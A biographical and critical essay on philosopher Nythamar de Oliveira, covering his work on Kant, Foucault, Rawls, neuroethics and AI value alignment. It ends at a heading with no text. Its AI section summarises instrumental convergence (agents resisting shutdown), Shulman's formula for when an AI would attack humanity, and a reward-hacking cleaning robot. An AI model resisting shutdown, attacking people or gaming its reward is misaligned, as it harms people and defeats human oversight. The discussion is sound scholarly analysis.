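# Nythamar de Oliveira's career and path to AI ethics

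## Education, posts and work on Kant, Foucault and Rawls, 1985 to 2011

Nythamar de Oliveira is a Brazilian philosopher who has taught at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS), in Porto Alegre, since 1999. In 2020 he began publishing on artificial intelligence, especially value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and aims. He came to it from ethics and political philosophy, where he had a long-standing interest in normativity, which concerns what people ought to do or believe rather than what they actually do. To explain where norms get their authority, he looked to Immanuel Kant, Michel Foucault and John Rawls, and to critical theory, a tradition of social philosophy begun by the Frankfurt School that aims to expose and reduce domination in society.

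### Training and posts

De Oliveira was born in Rio de Janeiro and attended a basic programme in electronic engineering before going to France to study theology. He took a bachelor's degree (1985) and a master's (1987) at the Reformed theological faculty in Aix-en-Provence, a master's in philosophy at Villanova University in Pennsylvania (1990) and a doctorate at the State University of New York at Stony Brook (1994). These dates come from his *Curriculum Vitae*, which gives thesis titles and advisers for each degree and is the better guide where shorter profiles disagree with it. A PhilPeople profile lists his undergraduate subjects at Aix as "philosophy and theology", while the CV lists only theology.

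His master's thesis at Aix was titled *Imago Dei et Utopie Sociale* (the image of God and social utopia). According to an older PhilPeople profile, it was about liberation theology, the Latin American movement that reads the Gospel as a demand to free the poor from oppression. At Villanova he wrote on Martin Heidegger's critique of Augustine. His adviser at Stony Brook was Kenneth Baynes, who had published a comparison of Kant, Rawls and Jürgen Habermas in 1992. De Oliveira would soon write about the same three philosophers.

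He was associate professor at the Federal University of Santa Catarina (UFSC) from 1994 to 1999. He spent 1997–98 at the New School for Social Research in New York, working under the American philosopher Richard J. Bernstein, with funding from CAPES, the Brazilian federal agency that evaluates and supports graduate programmes. He moved to PUCRS in 1999. His later PhilPeople profile lists him as Full Professor there "since 1999", but he signed *Affirmative action, recognition, self-respect* (de Oliveira, 2009) as Associate Professor, so he was probably promoted after that. PUCRS's own profile, *Nythamar Hilario Fernandes de Oliveira Junior*, also lists him as Full Professor but gives no date for the promotion.

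The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which pays for foreign scholars to do research in Germany, gave him a fellowship in 2004–05 to work on human rights, and he divided the time between the University of Kassel and the London School of Economics. A paper from this fellowship came out in 2006 in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie*, a leading German journal. He held a second Humboldt fellowship in 2012. In 2007–08 he was at the University of Toledo, Ohio, where he won a teaching award for Latino faculty, and he has kept a visiting professorship there since. His personal website marks several Toledo courses "DL", presumably distance learning, so the post may not have required long stays in Ohio.

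Both he and PUCRS highlight his fellowship from CNPq, Brazil's national research council, which dates from 1995. CNPq awards its research productivity fellowships, known as PQ, by competition. Researchers each propose a project lasting several years, outside specialists review it, and a committee from the discipline ranks the applicants on their projects and their records of publishing and supervising. Winners receive a monthly stipend on top of their salaries and must compete again when the term ends. For most of this period, the levels from lowest to highest were 2, 1D, 1C, 1B and 1A.

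Support over a quarter of a century suggests that successive committees of Brazilian philosophers kept judging de Oliveira's work worth funding. Neither his CV nor his PUCRS profile gives his fellowship level, and researchers can renew at level 2 repeatedly, so the length of the support doesn't show how highly the committees ranked him. The early awards may not have been PQ fellowships, since the first came in 1995, one year after his doctorate, and he lists the whole run from 1995 to 2020 simply as a "Fellowship". The 2023 reprint of his *On the Genealogy of Modernity* (2012) explicitly uses the PQ label for 2019–2024. His earlier CNPq projects included moral epistemology (2003–05), the foundations of human rights (2006–09) and the critique of power (2010–13).

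### Foucault against Habermas

The Foucault book began as his doctoral dissertation, *On the Genealogy of Modernity* (1994), on Kant, Friedrich Nietzsche and Foucault. Nova Science published the book in 2003. It has five chapters, while the dissertation had three, and the added chapters are on Hegel and aestheticism.

Foucault wrote histories of the asylum, the prison and sexuality to show how institutions and bodies of knowledge help to make the kinds of person they claim only to describe. He called this method genealogy, a word he took from Nietzsche. In 1985 Habermas, the leading critical theorist of his generation, argued that genealogy falls short of the rational standards any philosophy has to meet, and ends in scepticism or irrationalism. Put crudely, if every standard is a product of power, so is any standard Foucault uses to object to prisons.

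De Oliveira answers with a history of the modern idea of "man". Before Kant, philosophers could treat human nature as something given, such as an image of God. Kant replaced it with a being that gives itself the moral law. This being is both an object in nature, open to study like any other, and the subject whose reason sets the conditions for all such study. Foucault called it the "empirico-transcendental doublet". Kant joined the two halves by giving history a purpose, which is for humanity to become in fact what reason requires it to be. De Oliveira takes this as an inadvertent admission that the subject, since it needs history to complete it, was a historical product all along.

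Nietzsche went further and asked what drives the will to truth. He found a moral motive, *ressentiment*, the grudge of the powerless disguised as virtue. Foucault kept Nietzsche's suspicion, but de Oliveira stresses that he also kept Kant's question of who we are now and how we came to be this way. Foucault pursued it by asking how people become subjects of knowledge, subjects who act on others, and moral agents. On this reading, Foucault makes truth, normativity and value the object of his investigation, and Habermas was wrong to say that he evades them.

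This only partly answers Habermas, whose complaint was about whether a norm binds anybody, which is a separate question from how it came about. De Oliveira closes with an "ethics of self-care" that he describes as non-universalizable and noncognitivist, meaning that it doesn't claim to hold for everyone or to state moral truths. The position is consistent, but it gives a prisoner very little basis for objecting to a warden whose self-care takes a different form. By 2009 de Oliveira was endorsing the philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between Foucault's empirical insights and the normative problems in his writings, and so conceding a good part of Habermas's point.

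### Kant between Rawls and Habermas

If genealogy can't supply a standard that holds for everyone, the standard has to come from somewhere else. In *Critique of Public Reason Revisited*, de Oliveira (2000) looked for it in the debate between Rawls and Habermas, using Kant to judge between their positions.

Kant's test for a moral rule is whether you could will it, without contradiction, as a law for everybody. Rawls, the American author of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), turned the test into a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or religion. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and would allow inequalities only if these benefit the worst off and are attached to positions open to all on fair terms. Habermas moved the test from individual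 reasoning to discussion, so that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in free and reasoned debate.

In 1995 Habermas and Rawls debated each other in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Habermas objected that the original position doesn't secure the impartiality it is meant to. He also held that Rawls blurs the difference between whether a principle is justified and whether people can accept it, and that he puts liberal rights ahead of democratic self-rule. Rawls replied that Habermas was defending a comprehensive doctrine, a whole view of reason and morality, while he himself wanted only terms of cooperation that citizens with different religions and philosophies could share.

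Rawls and Habermas also drew the boundary of "public reason" in different places. Rawls applied it to parliaments, courts, election campaigns and voting, but not to churches, universities and voluntary associations. Habermas thought popular sovereignty starts in those unofficial places. De Oliveira takes much of this comparison from the philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who thought Rawls gave too much weight to an observer worried about stability and too little to participants trying to convince each other.

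Kant called our awareness that the moral law binds us a "fact of reason" and did not derive it from anything more basic. Rawls and Habermas both treat this as a dogmatic foundation and try to keep Kant's universalism without it. De Oliveira thinks they have misread him. Drawing on the Kant scholars Pierre Kerszberg and Onora O'Neill, he argues that the "fact" is reason's consciousness of its own law, not an ordinary fact from which the rest of morality is supposed to follow, and that Kant's method had already given up the search for Cartesian foundations. He therefore concludes that Rawls's political liberalism stays "much closer to Kant's political autonomy than Habermas wants to believe."

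This way of settling the dispute has an obvious weakness, because closeness to Kant matters only if both philosophers accept him as the standard. Habermas openly sides with Hegel's criticism that Kant's morality is too abstract. The article is more persuasive where de Oliveira criticizes both philosophers. In a complaint he would return to later, he says that each relies on a picture of the self without working it out, and that each becomes evasive when critics bring up the "concrete other", the particular person with a particular history.

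He also took a method from Rawls, which mattered more for his later work on AI than the verdict did. Rawls justified his principles by their fit with our considered judgments, in what he called reflective equilibrium, rather than deducing them from self-evident truths. In wide reflective equilibrium, one adjusts particular moral judgments, general principles and background theories until they fit together, and any of them can be revised.

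Two applicants are competing for the last place in a degree course. One scored 82 in the entrance exam after twelve years of private schooling. The other scored 79 after attending a school that had no physics teacher. Most people's first judgment is that the applicant who scored 82 should get the place, on the principle that places go to the best qualified. But most people also judge that a runner with a head start hasn't shown he is faster. These two judgments conflict, and examining them more closely won't resolve the conflict.

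Background theory can help. Suppose research shows that, at equal scores, pupils from poor schools go on to do better at university, and suppose we accept Rawls's idea that people with the same ability and drive should have the same prospects whatever their class. The principle then becomes "places go to those with the most promise, judged against the chances they have had", and the applicant who scored 79 gets in. But a medical board surely shouldn't license a less competent surgeon because she had a hard childhood, so we have to narrow the principle to cover access to training but not licences to practise. The result is still provisional, since better data showing that scores predict equally well for every kind of school would weaken part of the case for admitting the applicant.

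The standard worry is that this process only makes people's prejudices consistent, and that people who start from different judgments will reach different conclusions. Exposure to rival theories and to facts makes that less likely but can't rule it out. De Oliveira accepted the underlying view of justification. In a 2007 article on Rawls's conception of the person, whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Nythamar Oliveira'*, he reads political constructivism as a coherentist model of moral justification, in which beliefs support each other and none is the foundation for the rest.

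De Oliveira presented the same Kantian reading to a wider public in *Rawls* (2003), a pocket introduction for Brazilian readers that covers everything from the original position to the debate with Habermas in under eighty pages. It received at least one review, in Portuguese, which was fairly searching. The reviewer liked the account of the debate, especially the point that both men tie democracy to constitutional law. But the reviewer thought the book barely explained "overlapping consensus", the central idea of Rawls's later work, and regretted that it left out feminist and conservative critics. The most damaging criticism was that Kant's influence on Rawls became strong only from 1980, and that before then Rawls was trying to combine Kant with the economist's idea of rational choice. If that is right, the book makes Rawls seem more consistently Kantian than he was.

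There is little other sign of debate about these works. PhilArchive lists two citations for the 2000 article and five for his 1999 book, *Tractatus ethico-politicus*. Such an index probably misses much of what Brazilians write in Portuguese, so the true counts could be higher.

### Quotas and the phenomenological deficit

Critical theorists face a version of Foucault's difficulty. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, the best-known members of the first Frankfurt generation, wanted a theory that would help people to free themselves as well as describe their condition. But anyone who calls an arrangement domination needs a standard that domination hasn't already distorted. Habermas found his in communication, since people who try to convince one another already assume that reasons should settle the question. He then divided society into the lifeworld and systems. The lifeworld is the background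 of shared meanings, habits and skills that people draw on without noticing. Systems are the economy and the state administration, which coordinate people through money and power. Problems arise when systems "colonise" the lifeworld, as when a hospital's billing rules start to determine how nurses talk to patients.

Axel Honneth, a younger Frankfurt philosopher, thought this division was too neat and rebuilt the theory around recognition. He argued that people gain self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem only when others recognise them, and that struggles over withheld recognition lie behind social conflicts.

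De Oliveira accepted Honneth's correction and called the remaining gap the "phenomenological deficit of critical theory". Phenomenology is the study of experience as people live it, and the deficit is critical theory's inadequate account of lived, shared experience. His test case in the 2009 article was affirmative action in Brazil, especially university quotas for Black and Indigenous applicants.

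Brazilians had long described their country as a racial democracy, an idea associated with Gilberto Freyre's 1933 book on masters and slaves, though de Oliveira notes that the phrase never appears in it. He cites France Winddance Twine's research on the myth's effect within families, where Afro-Brazilian children learned not to talk about racism, even with their parents. Such a wrong leaves little trace in law, and it rarely comes up in public argument because the people who suffer it have learned to keep quiet. A critic who looks only at institutions, or only at the claims people make, will therefore miss it.

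Philosophers usually defend quotas in one of two ways. Redistributive liberals see them as compensation for past injustice and a route to fair opportunity, while followers of Honneth see them as a step towards a society without contempt. Louis Pojman objects to both that preferential treatment commits a second wrong to repair the first. De Oliveira replies by imagining a footrace in which some lanes are full of potholes and one is a moving walkway. He argues that evening out the lanes gives nobody an unfair lead.

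His own contribution, and the best idea in the article, is to bring Foucault back in. A quota is a technique of social control, since the state sorts citizens by race to hand out places. The same sorting can also make people visible as holders of rights, and so change how they see themselves. A quota therefore belongs to both the system and the lifeworld, which Habermas's division between the two doesn't accommodate well. De Oliveira also reports a warning from the sociologist Sérgio Costa that once race becomes an official category, it can flatten identities that in Brazil are mixed and fluid. He takes the warning seriously but doesn't explain how a quota would avoid the danger.

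The concept remains unclear. In the abstract, de Oliveira writes that the deficit "consists" in recasting the critique of power so as to reveal everyday practices of resistance, which describes a remedy rather than the problem. The article is about neglected experience but describes very little of it, with no testimony from students who entered through quotas and no evidence of what the quotas did for them. De Oliveira still used the term in titles until 2021 and reprinted the article in 2015 in a volume to which Honneth contributed. From 2012 he also coordinated a neurophilosophy group, where he approached the question of norms by way of the brain.

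## Neuroethics and the source of moral norms, 2012 to 2019

### Work at the Brain Institute

In August 2012 de Oliveira started research in neurophilosophy, which uses findings about the brain to work on philosophical questions about the mind. He has coordinated the neurophilosophy group at PUCRS's Brain Institute since that year. He brought an unresolved question from critical theory about why anyone ought to follow a norm if societies make their own norms and consist of evolved animals.

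With support from CNPq and the institute, he and twelve colleagues set out to study how people make moral decisions in everyday life and on Facebook. In his lecture slides, *Teoria Neurobioética das Emoções*, he mentions two games from behavioural economics. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the Dictator Game, the second player cannot refuse. Someone who offers half in the first game and almost nothing in the second was probably motivated by fear of refusal rather than generosity. The researchers planned to combine such tasks with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. De Oliveira's CV dates the project to 2012–19, but his main articles from 2013 and 2016 report no data from it, so their philosophical arguments rely on other people's experiments.

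The CV also lists him as a member of "the Clinical Bioethics Committee", but doesn't name the hospital or give dates. Such committees usually advise doctors and families on hard cases, such as whether to continue treating a patient who can't recover. According to his website, he served on PUCRS's research ethics committee from 2004 to 2007. Neither article discusses a case from his committee work.

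Neuroethics has two branches. The ethics of neuroscience covers what we may do with brain scans, implants and drugs. In *The Methods of Neuroethics*, Songhorian (2019) compares it to bioethics. The neuroscience of ethics uses brain research to understand moral judgment. De Oliveira treats the two as complementary, but the second interested him more.

His favourite concept from it is the "social brain", a set of brain structures, including the amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex, that help people perceive and respond to one another. The concept is associated with the hypothesis that the demands of living in groups drove the growth of the primate brain. De Oliveira warns against using the term to suggest that brain function alone explains social behaviour, since language and culture also shape the brain.

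### Can the brain tell us what we ought to do?

In *Recasting Naturalism and Normativity*, a chapter from an April 2013 workshop, de Oliveira asks why most Brazilian drivers ignore stop signs. They don't stop because the junction is quiet, no police officer is around, stopping risks a mugging, and nobody else stops. A social scientist could confirm all of this without explaining why drivers ought to stop, and it isn't obvious that more facts about the driver's brain would explain it.

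Naturalist philosophers hold that morality is part of nature and should be studied in continuity with the sciences. Patricia Churchland, a founder of neurophilosophy, describes morality as a scheme of social behaviour shaped by brain processes. In her account, people care about family and friends, recognise what others are thinking, solve shared problems such as dividing scarce goods, and learn local practices by imitation and reward. In *Revisitando o debate entre naturalismo e normatividade* (2013), de Oliveira grants that she argues for this "convincingly", but he rejects a stricter naturalism that reduces every "ought" to a description of natural facts or drops it altogether.

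By 2016 he was attributing the stricter view to Churchland and her husband Paul, who are known for eliminative materialism, the theory that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken folk psychology that neuroscience will replace. In *Revisiting the mind-brain reductionisms*, de Oliveira objects that this theory undermines moral beliefs along with all others. That is a good objection to eliminativism, but it doesn't apply to Patricia Churchland's account of morality, which relies on people having concerns and recognising those of others. He also tends to conflate reduction with elimination, although the discovery that water is H2O didn't show that water doesn't exist.

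By contrast, the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit held that some moral claims are true, and that irreducibly normative facts, which no natural or social science investigates, make them true. De Oliveira calls this a "stricter, conservative" view and argues against it using a general argument against foundations. He lists five kinds of norm: ethical, legal, linguistic, economic and epistemic (about what counts as knowledge). If one of them were the foundation for all the others, it would need an authority that depends on nothing further, which de Oliveira thinks amounts to a divine command. Philosophers can't assume divine commands, so he concludes that none of the five is the foundation. He adds that nature can't take God's place.

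The logic is valid, although the conclusion, as he writes it in symbols, denies that any of the five kinds of norm exists, and he needs to deny only that any of them is basic. The problem is the step from foundations to God. Parfit compared moral truths to mathematical ones, and arithmetic doesn't seem to need a lawgiver. De Oliveira points out that Platonic, Thomist and some Kantian theories included theology, but that doesn't show that every such theory must.

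The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard may be a harder opponent for him. She thinks naturalists neglect our capacity to do something simply because we think we ought to. De Oliveira quotes the objection in the 2013 article but doesn't answer it directly.

### Mitigated social constructionism

De Oliveira takes a middle position, mitigated social constructionism, in which people make norms but those norms are neither arbitrary nor reducible to facts about the brain. He compares moral values to money and government. The paper and ink of a banknote don't explain what it can buy, yet money needs some physical form, even if only a record on a computer. Similarly, norms depend on creatures with bodies, emotions and a need for cooperation, but describing those creatures doesn't fully explain the norms.

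He takes the biology from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. These patients scored normally on intelligence tests but were badly impaired in making personal and social decisions. Damasio took this as evidence that practical reasoning depends on emotion. He also extended the idea of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry within safe limits. He thinks laws and systems of justice similarly detect and correct harmful imbalances in societies.

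The philosophy comes from Jesse Prinz, whose *The Emotional Construction of Morals* de Oliveira translated into Portuguese. Prinz traces moral judgments to sentiments of approval and disapproval. He also defends "transformation naturalism", the view that nobody can step outside all their beliefs to check them, so we have to revise them from within. This fits Rawls's wide reflective equilibrium, which de Oliveira even likens to Damasio's social homeostasis. The comparison is risky because a society can stay in balance for a very long time while treating people abominably, as Brazil did during more than three centuries of slavery.

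The question remains why the driver ought to stop. In the workshop chapter, de Oliveira gives two accounts of what justifies a norm. On one, valid norms are justified because they are "fit for the survival" of the species. This answers the question, but it derives an "ought" from a biological fact and makes nature the foundation, which his own argument had ruled out. It also gives strange results, since the species would survive even if doctors neglected the dying. He repeats the wording in the lecture slides, which list his research up to 2024, so it was not a slip.

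On the other account, norms are justified when they emerge from reflective equilibrium, and brain research is one kind of evidence among several. Suppose a court sentences teenagers as adults on the assumption that they control their impulses as well as adults do. Evidence that they don't would count against the practice, though it wouldn't establish what the right sentence is. This account is much more plausible, but the justification comes from Rawls's method, which de Oliveira had adopted long before he joined the Brain Institute. The constructionism adds an account of where norms come from, but mostly restates the problem of why they bind anybody.

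Prinz's relativism creates a further difficulty. De Oliveira hoped to accept cultural relativism without moral relativism, so that norms could vary between societies while some remained valid for everyone. But on Prinz's definition, "you ought to free your slaves" is true only if keeping them is wrong by the values of both the speaker and the slaveholder. A slaveholder who saw nothing wrong with slavery would therefore have no obligation to free them. A critical theorist can hardly accept that, yet in 2016 de Oliveira wrote that Prinz's relativism "would make a lot of sense" for pluralist societies.

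### Ritalin and Adderall

He applied the approach to a practical question in *On Ritalin, Adderall, and Cognitive Enhancement* (de Oliveira, 2016), after speaking on the subject at the University of Miami's medical school that January. Doctors prescribe these stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and some healthy people take them to work or study better. De Oliveira asks whether it is acceptable for healthy people to use them this way, and whether doctors should help people function above the normal level as well as restore them to it.

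The neurologist Anjan Chatterjee compares such prescribing to cosmetic surgery and calls it "cosmetic neurology". He expects demand to be insatiable and thinks neurologists should get used to healthy patients who want better brains. De Oliveira counters with the drugs' dangers, including addiction, psychosis and heart failure, and the worry that achievements gained with them aren't authentic. He also expects enhancement to widen global inequality, with the richest tenth of adults owning about 85% of the world's wealth and the poorest half barely 1%. The concern about inequality applies more to expensive future technologies than to pills.

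De Oliveira's central argument is that neuroscience can't provide the ultimate grounds for any side, because a brain scan may show what happens when someone judges that taking Adderall is wrong, but not whether the judgment is justified. He describes three positions as "self-defeating": the conservative one that medicine should only treat illness, the liberal one that it may also improve healthy people, and the transhumanist hope of using technology to escape disease and suffering altogether. He doesn't explain how each defeats itself. He concludes that neuroethics should work by wide reflective equilibrium, with researchers revising provisional prescriptions as the evidence changes.

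In the abstract he goes further and claims that neuroethics, by showing that moral beliefs are irreducible, "allows for justifying" enhancement with drugs. This doesn't follow, because if facts about the brain can't settle whether enhancement is acceptable, they can't show that it is. The article also doesn't specify who may take which drugs, or under what rules.

De Oliveira could have taken the method further. A healthy student might, for example, ask a doctor for Ritalin before an entrance exam. Most of us have no objection to coffee, so an artificial boost can't be wrong in itself, but most of us would object if only rich applicants could buy a reliable advantage. The answer then depends heavily on the facts about the drugs. De Oliveira cites a 2013 review by Irena Ilieva and Martha Farah that found little conclusive evidence that the stimulants improve cognition in people without ADHD.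 The effects on motivation seemed at least as pronounced. Since the risks are real and the benefits doubtful, the doctor should probably refuse, though the answer would change if the drug were safe, cheap and effective. De Oliveira draws no such conclusion from the review.

De Oliveira avoided fixed principles because he objects to principlism, the common approach in bioethics that relies on respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. He thinks it either shuts out all competing principles in complex decisions or is too vague to explain where the four get their authority. Dall'Agnol (2018), in *Da neuroética à neurobioética*, argued instead that neuroethics rests on a mistaken scientistic basis and should become a "neurobioethics" built on principles such as respect for persons and social justice. De Oliveira is less scientistic than this criticism suggests, given his warnings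 about the social brain. But a few principles might have helped his article reach a verdict. De Oliveira included Dall'Agnol in collections he co-edited in 2019 and 2020, and later used the word "neurobioethics" in the title of his own slides.

The article ends with Latin America, where many neuroethics groups, including his own, belong to religious institutions. He wanted research there to serve public health, especially the care of ageing people, and predicted that neuroethics would become one of the region's most important interdisciplinary fields within five years.

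### Early interest in technology

De Oliveira's interest in technology during these years was mostly in devices that act on the brain. In September 2013 he gave a talk on engineering ethics and neurotechnologies at a Humboldt Foundation meeting in Campos do Jordão. The article he published that year is on a similar subject. He argues that the rules in engineers' codes of conduct, such as putting public safety first and avoiding deception, presuppose a moral justification that the codes don't supply. He warns that without one, applied ethics becomes a matter of fitting technology to a ready-made list. The same complaint applies to the lists of principles that companies and governments later wrote for AI.

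The Facebook project and a 2015 colloquium he organised on law, bioethics and information technology are better evidence that he was already thinking about digital life than *From Social to Cyber Justice*, a 2018 collection he edited with Marek Hrubec and Emil Sobottka. The collection seems relevant mainly because of its title, since his own chapter is about reflective equilibrium and the phenomenological deficit of critical theory.

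### Assessing Brazilian philosophy

From 2018 to 2022 de Oliveira coordinated the assessment of graduate programmes in philosophy at CAPES, where a programme needs a grade of at least 3 out of 7 to keep its recognition. The *Documento de Área* (2019), which he issued with two deputy coordinators, counted fifty programmes in philosophy. Only the University of São Paulo had a 7, and PUCRS was one of four with a 6. The Southeast had twenty programmes and the North had two, so he and his deputies made reducing regional inequality a priority.

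The main task was the assessment of 2017–2020, which CAPES's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2022) describes. Twenty-two consultants graded fifty-one programmes, under rules meant to keep them from assessing programmes in their own institutions and regions. Other committees had already ranked journals with the help of Google Scholar's h5 index, on which a journal scores 20 if twenty of its articles from the past five years have at least twenty citations each. They had also filtered 33,074 items that programmes had entered as "technical" products, such as translations and events, and divided about three thousand books and related works among forty reviewers.

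Parts of this assessment were rough. A technical fault left 405 books and chapters without a grade, and the consultants gave the lowest grade to those without the required files and the second-highest to the rest. CAPES published the form that set out the criteria, the *Ficha de Avaliação* (2020), in May of the last year under assessment, though it maintained that its standards for publications had not changed substantially.

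The job gave de Oliveira considerable influence over what Brazilian philosophy departments counted as good work, and experience running large committees. In the 2019 document, he and his deputies encouraged philosophers to work with other disciplines. They named computing and neuroscience as fields related to the philosophy of mind, and "new technologies" as a subject for ethics. De Oliveira still held the post when his first papers on AI appeared in 2020.

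## First work on AI and the research networks, 2020 to 2024

De Oliveira wrote his first papers on AI with Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, a doctoral student in philosophy at PUCRS who already had a master's in electrical engineering. By 2023 Corrêa was also a machine learning engineer and president of the PUCRS chapter of the AI Robotics Ethics Society (AIRES), according to the biographical note to Corrêa (2023), *Worldwide AI Ethics*. Corrêa's name comes first on their joint papers, and the acknowledgements of one begin "I would like to thank", so he probably did most of the drafting. De Oliveira's influence is easiest to see in the passages on David Hume and Jesse Prinz, whom he had also discussed in his work on neuroethics.

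### Teaching values to a machine

In *Dynamic Models Applied to Value Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020) start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A machine therefore won't acquire human values just by becoming more intelligent. They compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", which was also the difficulty in de Oliveira's work on naturalism and normativity.

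They add Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal, it is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and improves itself, so agents with very different goals may all resist anyone who tries to switch them off. Carl Shulman had put the danger into a formula. If P is the agent's estimated chance of winning a fight with humanity, it will attack only if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation),

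where EU is the expected utility of each outcome to the agent. For example, if success is worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 60, the agent attacks once it puts its chances above 60%.

Corrêa and de Oliveira then review ways of giving a machine better goals. Programmers can write rules, as in the older symbolic tradition of AI, but a rule works only as well as the machine represents the situations it covers. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who drew on Heidegger, argued that no finite mind can hold a complete representation of the world, and that symbols get their meaning from a lifetime of dealing with things. Corrêa and de Oliveira also object that symbolic models ignore time, whereas living creatures have to react within milliseconds.

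Neural networks learn from data instead. In supervised learning, people label examples and the network learns to predict the labels. The paper repeats a well-known anecdote about a network that learned to spot military vehicles among trees, then failed on new pictures. The photographs with vehicles were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A network learning values from labelled examples could likewise pick up something that merely tends to accompany good behaviour.

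In reinforcement learning, the machine tries to maximise a numerical reward. *Dynamic Cognition Applied to Value Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, a retitled version of the paper by Corrêa and de Oliveira, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for the dirt it sucks up. The robot can earn more reward by emptying its container and sucking up the same dirt again than by cleaning the office.

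In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what people want from what they do. But people's choices are inconsistent, so a machine watching a smoker who wants to quit might conclude that he values cigarettes. In a cooperative variant, the machine tries to maximise a person's reward while remaining uncertain what that reward is, which gives it a reason to learn from the person. This is probably the strongest rival to the authors' proposal, and they dismiss it in one sentence, citing ambiguity and coordination. The retitled version leaves it out. The authors also consider it unsafe to make people part of the reward system, because a machine could gain by manipulating them.

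Their alternative is situated embodied dynamics, a framework from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer. A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states, an ordered set of times and a rule that takes each state to a later one. A pendulum is one, since its angle and speed now determine its angle and speed a moment later. Beer treats the brain, the body and the environment as three such systems, each continuously changing the others. Someone running to catch a high ball can adjust her pace so that the ball keeps rising steadily in her view, without calculating where it will land. Each step changes what she sees next, so the catch depends on her eyes, her legs and the ball as well as her brain.

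Corrêa and de Oliveira suspect that pursuing a goal is often like this, and that engineers have failed to teach machines values because they look for values in stored rules or reward scores. De Oliveira similarly complains that critical theory neglects lived experience.

The paper doesn't explain how to build such a machine. It contains no algorithm, training procedure or test, and it doesn't specify which variables would correspond to a value or how an engineer would know that the machine had learned the right ones. It acknowledges that its framework, like the symbolic and neural ones, can't be proved or refuted, and that a complete theory of cognition would probably use all three. A more basic problem is that having a body doesn't seem to help. The cleaning robot has a body and responds to its surroundings from moment to moment, but it still cheats. The framework also doesn't answer Hume,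 because it only describes behaviour.

Developers have since relied on the kind of training the paper warned against. MAI Alignment's *Dynamic Normativity and Value Alignment* (2025) explains that they learn a reward function from people's preferences, train a language model to score well on it, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. The paper's objections have held up better than its proposal. Reward hacking is still a problem, but although the paper suggested that a machine might need a design very close to a human being's to understand human concepts, language models discuss human values fluently without a body.

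### Deciding between moral theories

Even a machine that could learn values perfectly would have to learn particular people's values, and people disagree. In *Metanormativity*, Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020) ask what someone should do when she doesn't know which moral theory is right. Their examples are about people, but Corrêa presents the same question as part of AI value alignment in *Incerteza moral e Meta normatividade*, a Portuguese article he wrote alone.

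One simple answer is to follow whichever theory you find most credible. Corrêa and de Oliveira object that this ignores the stakes. If you are 51% confident in a theory that mildly favours an action and 49% confident in one that calls it an atrocity, you would go ahead. They prefer the philosopher William MacAskill's rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each action, you multiply the value each theory gives it by your credence in that theory (how likely you think it is to be true), add up the results and choose the action with the highest total:

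EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here C is credence and CW is choiceworthiness. In the paper's example, Ana is choosing between a meatloaf worth 10 to her and a cheese loaf worth 5. She has 30% credence in a theory on which a cow's death counts as −100 and 70% credence in one on which it counts as 0.

| | Cattle matter (30%) | Cattle don't matter (70%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
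| Meatloaf | −90 | 10 | −20 |
| Cheese loaf | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The meatloaf scores 0.3 × (−90) + 0.7 × 10 = −20, so Ana should buy the cheese loaf, although she thinks cattle probably don't matter. She should buy it as long as her credence that they matter is above 5%. This result depends mostly on the figure of −100, and a theory that gave a still larger negative number could determine her choice even if she thought it almost certainly false.

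The rule also needs a common unit. If a utilitarian and a defender of animal rights each score the two loaves, there may be no way to convert one's points into the other's. MacAskill's remedy is variance voting, which rescales the scores so that each theory's have the same variance, a measure of spread. Corrêa and de Oliveira try it on a case in which the meatloaf scores 1,000 and the cheese loaf 5 under the theory that ignores cattle, and they get the cheese loaf again.

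That result comes from an arithmetic mistake. They divide the scores by the variance, but equalising variances requires dividing by its square root, the standard deviation. Their method leaves the second theory with about a tenth of the first one's influence per unit of credence, simply because the second uses bigger numbers. With the correct division, the better loaf under each theory scores 1 and the other scores −1, and the meatloaf wins by 0.4 to −0.4. When they add uncertainty about whether buying meat increases animal suffering, they also mistakenly count Ana's enjoyment of the meal only if the suffering occurs, but correcting this doesn't change the verdict.

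For theories that only rank actions, the paper uses MacAskill's version of the Borda rule, in which an option's score under a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. Ana now has 35% credence in a theory that ranks a steakhouse first, a vegetarian restaurant second and a fast-food place third. She has 34% in one that ranks them vegetarian, fast food, steakhouse, and 31% in one that ranks them fast food, vegetarian, steakhouse. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would choose the steakhouse. Weighting the Borda scores by credence gives the vegetarian restaurant 0.68, fast food −0.08 and the steakhouse −0.60. The vegetarian restaurant wins because no theory ranks it last.

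The article responds to the charge that all this favours consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. It argues that theories with numbers contain more information, and that theories like Kant's are a special case that offers only a ranking. A Kantian would not accept this, since he thinks murder is forbidden, not just ranked last. The article is also hard to reconcile with *Dynamic Models*, which treated the inconsistency of human preferences as a reason to distrust utility functions. In the article, someone who knowingly chooses the lower-scoring action counts as "non-normative".

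### Two hundred sets of guidelines

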